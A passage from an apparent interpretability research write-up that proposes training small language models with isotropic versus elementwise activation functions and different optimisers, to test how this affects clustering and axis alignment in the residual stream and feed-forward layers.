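Neither Wu and Papyan nor Elhage and colleagues replaced a language model's elementwise activation functions with isotropic ones, the change that removed most of the beams in Bird's autoencoders. Their results therefore do not show how this change would affect a language model's clusters. An experiment could test this by training four versions of a small model on the same stories, pairing each type of activation function with both Adam and an optimiser that treats all directions alike. Researchers would need to measure clustering and axis alignment separately, both in the residual stream and inside the feed-forward layers.

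If the symmetry argument is right, the version with isotropic functions and a rotation-equivariant optimiser should show no systematic alignment in either place, provided its normalisation and initial weights also treat all directions alike. It could still form clusters. Comparing it with an untrained copy would show how much of the clustering within a text comes from attention with random weights. Changing which next tokens share a label would show how much of the clustering across texts depends on the task.
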